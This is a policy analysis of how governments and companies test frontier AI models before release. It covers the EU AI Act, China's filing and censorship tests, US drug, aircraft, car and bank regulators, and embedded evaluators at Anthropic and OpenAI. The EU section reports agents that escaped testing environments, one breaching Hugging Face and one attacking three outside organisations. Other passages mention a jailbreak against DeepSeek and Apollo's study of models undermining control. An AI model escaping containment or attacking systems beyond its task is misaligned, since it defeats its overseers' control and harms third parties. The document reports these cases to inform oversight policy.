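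Companies that sign the Code must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They commit to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable" (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*), and each company makes that judgement itself. Its report to the AI Office must describe how it has used the model to develop or evaluate other models, and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so companies should test for that as well.

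The Code requires more outside evaluation than the Act does. Before releasing a systemic-risk model, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to its own staff. The company can skip the outside test only if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none.

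The first exception should rarely help a developer whose new model is clearly more capable than anything before it. The second is harder to judge, because few organisations can test for something like weapons risk, and the company decides whom to approach. The company also usually pays its evaluators, so it can choose not to rehire a critical one. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and how independent evaluators should be, and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

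After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model. These evaluators could produce findings that the company did not commission, and any of those findings might give the AI Office a reason to start its own evaluation.

### Staff, experts and contractors

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the figures in answer to a Polish member of the European Parliament. After news of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, he had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

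The safety unit is less than half the size of UK AISI's technical staff, and it has to both understand the models and write requests that will survive a legal challenge. It gets some help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos.

The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, which can help make up for its small staff. Some could come from its Scientific Panel, which has 60 members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work in universities, and they serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can also alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which gives people outside the Commission a formal way to prompt an investigation.

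In 2025 the Commission also invited bids from contractors for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, with separate contracts for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The total is roughly an eighth of what UK AISI spends in a year. Contractors could build and run tests, but Commission staff would still have to decide whether the results justify a demand or a fine.

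The AI Office also has limited independence. The amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines the office as a function of the Commission. The Commission promotes Europe's AI industry and conducts trade talks with Washington, so industrial and trade interests would probably influence a decision to withdraw an American model, alongside the testers' findings.

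### The agents that escaped

Incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models led to the Commission's first inquiries, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment to do so. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

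Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. The notification suggests that OpenAI thought the Act might apply, though a cautious company might report an incident even if it thought the Act did not apply. The Act defines a serious incident fairly narrowly, as one involving death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a software platform qualifies only if it causes one of these harms. The Code covers such break-ins more clearly, because it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, with a first report within five days.

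In July the AI Office could not compel either company to answer questions, because the Commission's enforcement powers did not start until August 2026, a year after companies' duties under the Act took effect. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that officials planned to rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel until then. If the Commission ever tries to fine OpenAI, the company could argue that the Commission had no power to impose fines when the breach happened.

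The new powers took effect on August 2. Later that month, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used them for the first time by demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, says the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. The two reports may describe separate rounds of requests or the same one.

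Virkkunen gave more detail on October 9, at a special Scientific Panel meeting on loss of control. The first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). They covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. It also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

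On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies".

By then the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months without announcing an evaluation of either company's models. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same period. An inquiry at this speed will usually be about models that their developers have already replaced, although a careful regulator may well need four months to prepare a case.

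### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Both breaches happened during testing, and the Act exempts a good deal of research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiries together with doubts about whether the law covers rogue models that escape. The companies could rely on three passages:

- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service.
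- Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer builds and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development.
- Article 3(63) leaves models in research, development or prototyping before release out of the definition of a general-purpose model.

Recital 25, part of the Act's official explanation of its aims, supports a broad reading of the exclusion. It cites freedom of science and extends the exclusion to research aimed at making a product. On this reading, lawmakers did not mean the Act to cover a company's tests of an unreleased model. The exclusion is sensible because developers need to find a model's dangers before they can fix them, and a company that risks a fine for every failed test may test less.

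The Commission has several possible answers. The simplest is that Article 2(8) protects activity before a model goes on the market, so it would protect the companies much less if the escaped agents ran on models they were already selling in Europe.

Officials could also point to Article 55, which requires providers to reduce risks that stem from a model's "development". That word would have little effect if the Act ignored everything before release. Companies must also notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will pass the threshold, which again suggests that the Act covers the period before release. This reading is plausible, but the companies could also plausibly reply that these duties attach only to models that eventually reach the market, and that lawmakers wanted the AI Office to have early notice without regulating each experiment.

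Article 2(8) also makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which it does not exclude from the Act. The Act defines this as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a simulated environment, to gather data. A model that accidentally escapes and hacks a real company is outside the laboratory, but the incident fits that definition poorly because nobody intended to test the model on Hugging Face.

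Pistillo, of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act does not cover tests before a model's first internal use. He argues that it does apply once a company puts the model to work, for example writing code for its staff, unless the model serves only scientific research. He calls the question open because the Act never explicitly mentions internal use.

The Commission's guidance partly supports him. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), its set of questions and answers, explains that a model can count as being on the market when its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service itself. The exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. However, under the Act, putting a system into service for one's own use only includes use "in the Union". A company that kept a new model among its staff in San Francisco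 would therefore have a good defence, but a weaker one if it shared the model with a European office.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would probably have a better case on that basis than if it tried to regulate the tests directly. If a company already sells powerful models in Europe, officials can ask whether it had considered that its agents might escape and whether its safeguards matched its assessment, using the escape as evidence. The Commission would still have to connect the failure to a model the Act covers.

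Even if the companies win this argument, other laws still limit whom their agents may attack. Article 2(8) requires pre-release research to comply with other EU law, and national laws against hacking also apply, but the AI Office does not enforce those laws.

Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International, *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?*, 2026). If the Commission fines a company over the escapes, the Court of Justice could decide whether she is right. A ruling for the company would confirm that the AI Office has firm powers only from the day a model is released. Europe would then depend on voluntary cooperation for earlier access, much as Britain and the United States do. To change that, the EU would have to amend the exemption, which the July 2026 amendments left in place.

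## China: security assessment and filing before public release

Before offering a chatbot to the public in China, a company must assess the service's security and file the service with the internet regulator, whose officials also test the model. American and British testers need a developer's consent to test a model, and the EU's AI Office mostly acts after release. The Chinese tests mainly concern what a model says, especially about politics, and whether its developer obtained the training data lawfully. They hardly cover whether a model could help someone do things like break into a network.

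### Which services have to file

The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies issued in July 2023. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). Officials had already used those terms in 2018 rules on forums, blogs and chat rooms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk study based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports that the terms now cover all typical public chatbots and image generators, including those that customers reach through an API.

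China's filing requirement depends on a service's public reach, whereas American and European lawmakers often use the computing power spent on training. A small company has to file its chatbot, but no filing is needed for a huge model that only researchers use. Fortune (2023) reported that the rules exempt research and technology developed for use in other countries.

A company with its own model completes a national filing, while a company whose app only calls a model somebody else has filed registers with its local internet office. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

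### From the company's own tests to a filing number

The company first tests its own data and model, then applies through the local office. Officials then test the model directly over several cycles, according to ChinaTalk. Once the filing is complete, the national regulator publishes it. An older registration for algorithms is largely a formality by comparison. It is unclear how local and national officials divide the testing. The lawyers' accounts sometimes contradicted each other, and ChinaTalk found the procedures "poorly formalized and constantly changing".

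In practice, China's filing procedure works much like prior approval. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that most generative models need the regulator's approval before public release. The Journal's sources said companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

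Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). By then the city had filed 216 large models, more than anywhere else in the country. The two-month average is about twice the maximum length of the voluntary American review, and individual filings, or those in less experienced cities, may take longer.

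The number of generative AI services filed with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* puts the total at 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts it at 748 a year later. By October 31, 2026, the total had reached 1,245, including 133 filings added in September and October, and local offices had registered another 955 apps.

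### What a model has to score

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out the tests and took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so the legal duty still comes from the Interim Measures, but its drafters wrote it to support filing. They came from 41 organisations, including several universities, a research institute of the police ministry, and companies that have to pass the tests, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

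| What is tested | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
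| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The questions come from banks that the company must update at least once a month. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, far fewer than the Journal's sources described in 2024. Officials may have asked for more than the written minimum, or companies may have prepared more to be safe.

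The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any outside filtering, so a company can't pass by adding a strict filter to a model that gives unacceptable answers. It also can't pass by training the model to avoid every sensitive subject, because the questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. The model has to give acceptable answers about politics and refuse only the clearly forbidden questions.

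Because the pass marks are averages, a model can fail every question on one subject and still pass. Suppose the main bank has 2,000 questions, of which 50 concern separatism, the minimum for that subject. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that got only those 25 wrong would score 97.5% and pass comfortably. But officials can concentrate on one subject when they run their own tests, and they probably would with separatism.

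A 90% average would be a poor standard for dangerous knowledge, because a safeguard against weapons misuse that fails one time in ten is little use against someone who keeps asking. British testers therefore look for a single jailbreak that works, and don't usually judge safeguards by an average.

### Political content, lawful data and dangerous capabilities

An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks: eight under "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two kinds of inaccurate or useless answers in services such as medicine and finance. The first group includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography.

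The standard gives the first two groups the most weight. Each of their 17 risks needs at least 50 questions in the main bank, while each of the others needs at least 20. The list of questions to refuse has to cover only those 17 risks. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the digital newsstand Magzter, the rules that Beijing formalised in November 2025 include an "ideological test" that chatbots must pass before going public.

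The rules on data are closer to European ones. A company must have consent to train on personal information, respect copyright, and avoid scraping websites that prohibit it. It may not use a source whose content is more than 5% illegal or harmful. Assessors check much of this by reading a sample of the company's records, so they depend on honest record-keeping. CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable in an industry where companies compete fiercely and often replace their models.

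The list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological weapons, hacking skills, self-replication or escape from human control. An assessor could still mark down some dangerous answers, such as a recipe for nerve gas, because the list includes content that endangers national security and anything else prohibited by law. In the main test, assessors ask the model questions and judge its answers. They don't give it tools and a target network, as British testers do, or measure how much it helps a novice in the laboratory.

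The standard requires companies to check regularly for backdoors and software flaws, monitor for attempts to hijack the model through its inputs, and separate the computers used for training from those that serve customers. These measures protect the service from attackers, but they don't include testing how much the model could help an attacker.

DeepSeek's service was among those filed by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Yet in the American centre's tests that September, a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer nearly every malicious request. The comparison isn't perfect, since the filing covers a service in China and the American centre may have tested a different version. Even so, the Chinese assessment probably didn't require strong safeguards against misuse.

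### New rules and new worries in 2025 and 2026

Officials have extended the system to new kinds of product. Rules on human-like AI services, such as AI companions, came into force in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. According to a University of Cologne blog, providers must do a security assessment when they launch, when they make major technical changes, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A growing service therefore needs another assessment when it reaches a user threshold, even if its model hasn't changed. The regulator has also begun to file AI services that run on phones. The national standard requires these services to filter content on the device and be able to hand over safety logs.

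Enforcement reaches beyond the filed services. Merits & Tree report that the first stage of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of services and apps filed or registered by October. The products may have broken many different rules, but with so many of them, a lot of AI seems to reach the Chinese public without a proper check. App stores can help close that gap. In November, Apple added a page where developers can submit declarations about generative AI in apps for mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

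Concern about dangerous capabilities has grown too, so far mostly in documents that aren't used to decide whether a service can launch. The committee behind the national standard also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the framework's second version showed growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on content. A third version followed in September 2026. That month the regulator itself drew attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*.

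President Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, his first known use of the phrase specifically about AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary, cautions that Chinese leaders may not mean the same thing by it as Western safety researchers do. "Control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or to a preference for domestic technology.

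More relevant tests may be coming. Chinese authorities have started to build a safety benchmark for AI models, according to Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. But the concerns named include data leaks and hallucinations, which are fairly ordinary faults. In November, Bloomberg reported plans for standards that would apply from development to deployment and address the possibility of AI escaping human control, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports gave no timetable.

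China also has a rough counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Universities and research institutes formed it in February 2025, largely to represent Chinese AI safety work internationally. It has no known power over filing and was not among the organisations that drafted the standard. So the people in China who discuss catastrophic risks with foreign testing bodies are mostly not the officials who decide whether a chatbot can launch.

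### Rapid releases under a compulsory check

China's experience is good evidence that a government can require testing before release without halting releases. More services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American developers.

The check may have delayed some releases. When the rules came out in 2023, Alibaba and Baidu had not yet released their tools to the public, and experts told Fortune that the companies were probably waiting for the final text. Nobody knows how many products companies dropped or weakened to pass the check. The number of filings is also weak evidence about frontier models, because most of the 1,245 services are surely much less capable than the leading ones.

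The system is quicker than a test of dangerous capabilities would be, partly because assessors can ask a few thousand questions in days. Skilled people need much longer to test seriously whether a model can attack a network. Under the standard, a company should repeat its safety assessment in-house after an important update. If officials insisted on testing each new version themselves, companies would probably release fewer of them.

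A mandate also serves the aims of the government that writes it. Carvao writes that the American and Chinese governments both want to see powerful models early, but that China's system is tied to censorship and state supervision. Chinese officials have the legal power that Western testing bodies lack, and they have used it mainly to check what chatbots say. A Western government with the same power might choose better tests, or it might add political ones. Carvao therefore wants Congress to limit any American review to clearly defined dangers, with deadlines and a right of appeal.

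### Published weights and internal models

The filing rules are strongest where a company runs a service for people in China. The standard defines a generative AI service as one that provides content "to the public", which excludes models that a company uses only for its own work. A Chinese developer could therefore use a powerful model internally to speed up its research without filing it, as an American developer could.

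The rules apply less clearly to a company that publishes weights but runs no service. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing could certainly stop such releases, through the law or by other means. Beijing allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials evidently thought the risk acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state watches online platforms closely and the best models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Webster thinks a serious cyber threat to China itself is a more likely reason for a clampdown.

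The government has since moved towards a separate check on model weights. On October 16, 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

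Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, which the account said the proposed controls would not cover. The American export order against Anthropic, by contrast, cut off online access. China's proposal is aimed at the point when a model leaves its developer's control, which nobody can reverse. But an export licence wouldn't necessarily involve a safety test. Officials could use it only to keep valuable technology in China, and a model could pass both the filing and the licensing without anyone in government testing whether it can hack.

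## How regulators of drugs, aircraft, cars and banks divide testing from approval

American regulators of drugs, aircraft, cars and banks all leave much of the testing to the companies they oversee, which have the products, the data and most of the engineers. The regulators differ in who decides whether the results are good enough, and when.

| | Drugs | Aircraft | Cars | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
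| Legal trigger | Applying to sell a new drug | Applying to certify a new or changed design | None before sale; a suspected defect afterwards | Holding a bank licence |
| Who tests | The company | The manufacturer, with some of its staff acting for the regulator | The maker, while the regulator tests samples | The bank, with government examiners checking |
| Who decides | The regulator | The regulator or its delegates | The maker, unless the regulator orders a recall | The bank's managers, within limits the regulator enforces |
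| Time taken | Years of trials, then 10 months for a standard review | Five to nine years for a new design | None before sale | Continuous at the largest banks |
| Funding | Company fees and taxes | Taxes, while manufacturers pay the delegates | Taxes | Mainly charges on banks and the Federal Reserve's own income |

### Drugs: company trials and government approval

A drug company pays for its own trials, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell the drug. It sends the agency data on individual patients so that reviewers can redo the company's analysis.

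Congress arrived at this rule in two steps. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the time the company gave up in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Later that year, Congress replaced the waiting period with a requirement that the FDA expressly approve new drugs.

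Some American AI proposals would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. If Kelsey had worked under a deadline she could not restart, thalidomide would probably have gone on sale.

By the late 1980s the main complaint about the FDA was that it was too slow, and people with AIDS protested outside its offices. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews in return for accepting deadlines. The deadline is now ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one, and for a wholly new drug that period starts 60 days after the company applies. The fee for an application with new clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year, whether or not the FDA approved the drug. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing drugs.

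The fees sped up approvals by letting the FDA hire more reviewers, and typical approval times fell from around two years to around one during the 1990s. Critics think the fees also gave the industry influence over the agency, because Congress must renew them every five years and the FDA first negotiates its performance goals with the industry. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although its outside advisers had overwhelmingly found the evidence unconvincing. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with the manufacturer. The case looks like regulatory capture, but it doesn't show that the fees caused it.

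The evidence against the deadlines is better. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the danger comes from rushing to finish, which a government could avoid while still charging fees. The short American review of AI models may carry the same risk.

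Funding a testing body through fees would give AI companies more leverage over it than drug companies have over the FDA. In a typical year, many companies together send the FDA more than a hundred applications for new drugs and new uses. If five frontier developers shared the testing body's cost equally, each would supply a fifth of its fee income.

In *Safe before sale*, a 2023 study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Stein and Dunlop still see the FDA as a useful example for AI regulation. They want developers to have to prove that their models are safe and to pass several approval points during development. Carpenter, who co-wrote the deadline study, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the range of possible harms is unknown, the harms can spread beyond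 the user, and several companies may shape a model before it reaches anyone. They think better tests and experience with other rules could reduce some of these problems.

A pill's chemistry also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools within weeks. Drug review is slow by comparison. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a ten-month review of the first model would have ended long after the second replaced it.

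### Aircraft: the manufacturer's staff act for the regulator

A manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts on its behalf. They remain on the company's payroll but are supposed to put the FAA's interests first. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but under a system it introduced in 2005, it authorises a whole company unit, and Boeing could choose its own representatives.

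Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the 737 MAX and received approval in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor led software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including the one that covered MCAS. Meanwhile, Boeing had given MCAS more power over the plane, but key FAA engineers did not know how much. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA understood MCAS too poorly to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

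The House transportation committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing's representatives, in which 39% of those who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure". The committee also found cases in which representatives knew about a safety problem and did not tell the FAA.

A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Department nevertheless defended delegation in January 2020 as an effective part of a very safe system. Congress kept delegation but tightened it that December. The FAA must now approve the individual representatives, and companies face penalties for interfering with them.

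A small AI testing body might likewise be tempted to delegate testing to developers, whose staff know how to run the tests and already have the model. The MAX inquiries suggest that a regulator that delegates needs enough expertise to notice what its delegates have left out. Delegation would also create a conflict of interest, because developers' engineers are often partly paid in shares. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which would exclude many of these engineers.

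Late changes are the other problem. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during certification, and the FAA's information about it was out of date. AI developers routinely make late changes too. For example, OpenAI changed both o1 and GPT-6.2 Astra between the government tests and launch. Delegated testers inside a company might see such changes sooner than outsiders, but this would help the regulator only if the testers were free to report them.

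### Cars: self-certification, sample tests and recalls

An American carmaker certifies that its own cars meet federal safety standards before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some of the cars from dealers and tests them, so the maker cannot supply a specially prepared one. The agency also publishes crash-test ratings, which shoppers use and makers advertise. If it finds a safety defect after an investigation, it can order a recall, though makers usually start recalls themselves.

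This approach doesn't delay new products, but drivers may be the first to discover a fault. Engineers at General Motors knew for about a decade that some of the company's ignition switches could slip out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. In 2007 and 2010, NHTSA staff looked at related crashes, but the agency did not open a formal investigation. General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed weaknesses in how NHTSA collected and analysed safety data.

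A Tesla recall is closer to what an AI recall might look like. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent the repair over the internet. Four months later, after at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked. Even when a company can change every customer's software overnight, a regulator still has to test the new version.

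AI developers cannot yet certify themselves in the same way, because they have no equivalent of the car standards. Those standards set the speed at which a car must hit a barrier and the maximum forces allowed on the crash-test dummy, but no law sets a comparable limit on how much a model may help with a cyberattack. An AI testing body could copy NHTSA's dealership purchases by using a model as an ordinary customer, but it would then see only the version with safeguards.

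NHTSA can detect a defect from a pattern of complaints and crashes, each limited in scale. But if the first known accident with an AI model were a catastrophe, a recall would come too late.

### Banks: examiners inside the firm

Drug and aircraft regulators approve products, whereas bank regulators supervise companies. Federal law requires a full examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months, and the largest banks have permanent teams of examiners, who often work inside the bank. Banks must by law give examiners access to their records. Supervisors can order a bank to stop a risky practice, fine it or remove its executives.

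Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 even though supervisors had these powers. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The bank had tripled in size in two years. Supervisors underestimated its weaknesses as it grew, and were too slow to make managers fix the problems they did identify.

Examiners who work alongside bankers may also come to see things the bankers' way. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers before the financial crisis. Beim found that many were too deferential to the banks. Bank regulators now rotate their examiners, and some senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined.

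In September 2026, Dario Amodei cited bank supervision when he promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The arrangement that followed resembles bank supervision mainly in that the evaluators work inside the company.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving "employee-like access" to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

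The first results came three weeks later and concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which a pre-release test would not measure. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

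Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say this only because it had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers move faster. Withholding it protects Anthropic's business, though people worried about a race between AI companies might also want it kept private.

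A House of Commons committee has tried to see the redacted material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused in a letter of December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Bank examiners' reports are mostly secret too, but the examiners work for a public authority that can act on the full version. No public body is known to have the full version in Anthropic's case.

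METR has still shown some independence. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5, together with the assessment. In the review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A bank supervisor who disagreed with a bank about such a threshold could order it to act, whereas METR can only publish its view.

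*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answered no in September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority, and that some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses those ties, and Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ones might have to step aside from an audit. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it, but its lack of authority is harder to dispute.

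### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations have narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic and with bank supervision.

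| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of access | Law | The company's consent | The company's consent |
| What they can see | The bank's records | About what the company's own risk assessors see | A few models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Who pays them | Mostly banks, through compulsory charges | Not Anthropic | Not OpenAI, which covers only costs such as computing |
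| Who can redact | The regulator, which keeps most reports secret | Anthropic, within agreed categories | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
| If the company ignores them | Orders, fines or removal of executives | They can publish their view | They can appeal to a board committee and publish |

OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. The largest restriction is that Transluce may publish results only on released models, although it will examine at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn least about internal models, even though it has no other way to find out about them. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, so people above OpenAI's managers will have a chance to act on them.

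Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine attempts to control them, including during training and internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, according to Apollo's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

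Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. This keeps Apollo from repeating rumours. But Boeing's representatives knew things that were missing from the documents the FAA saw, and an OpenAI employee might be the only source of information about a similar problem. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still report that it declined.

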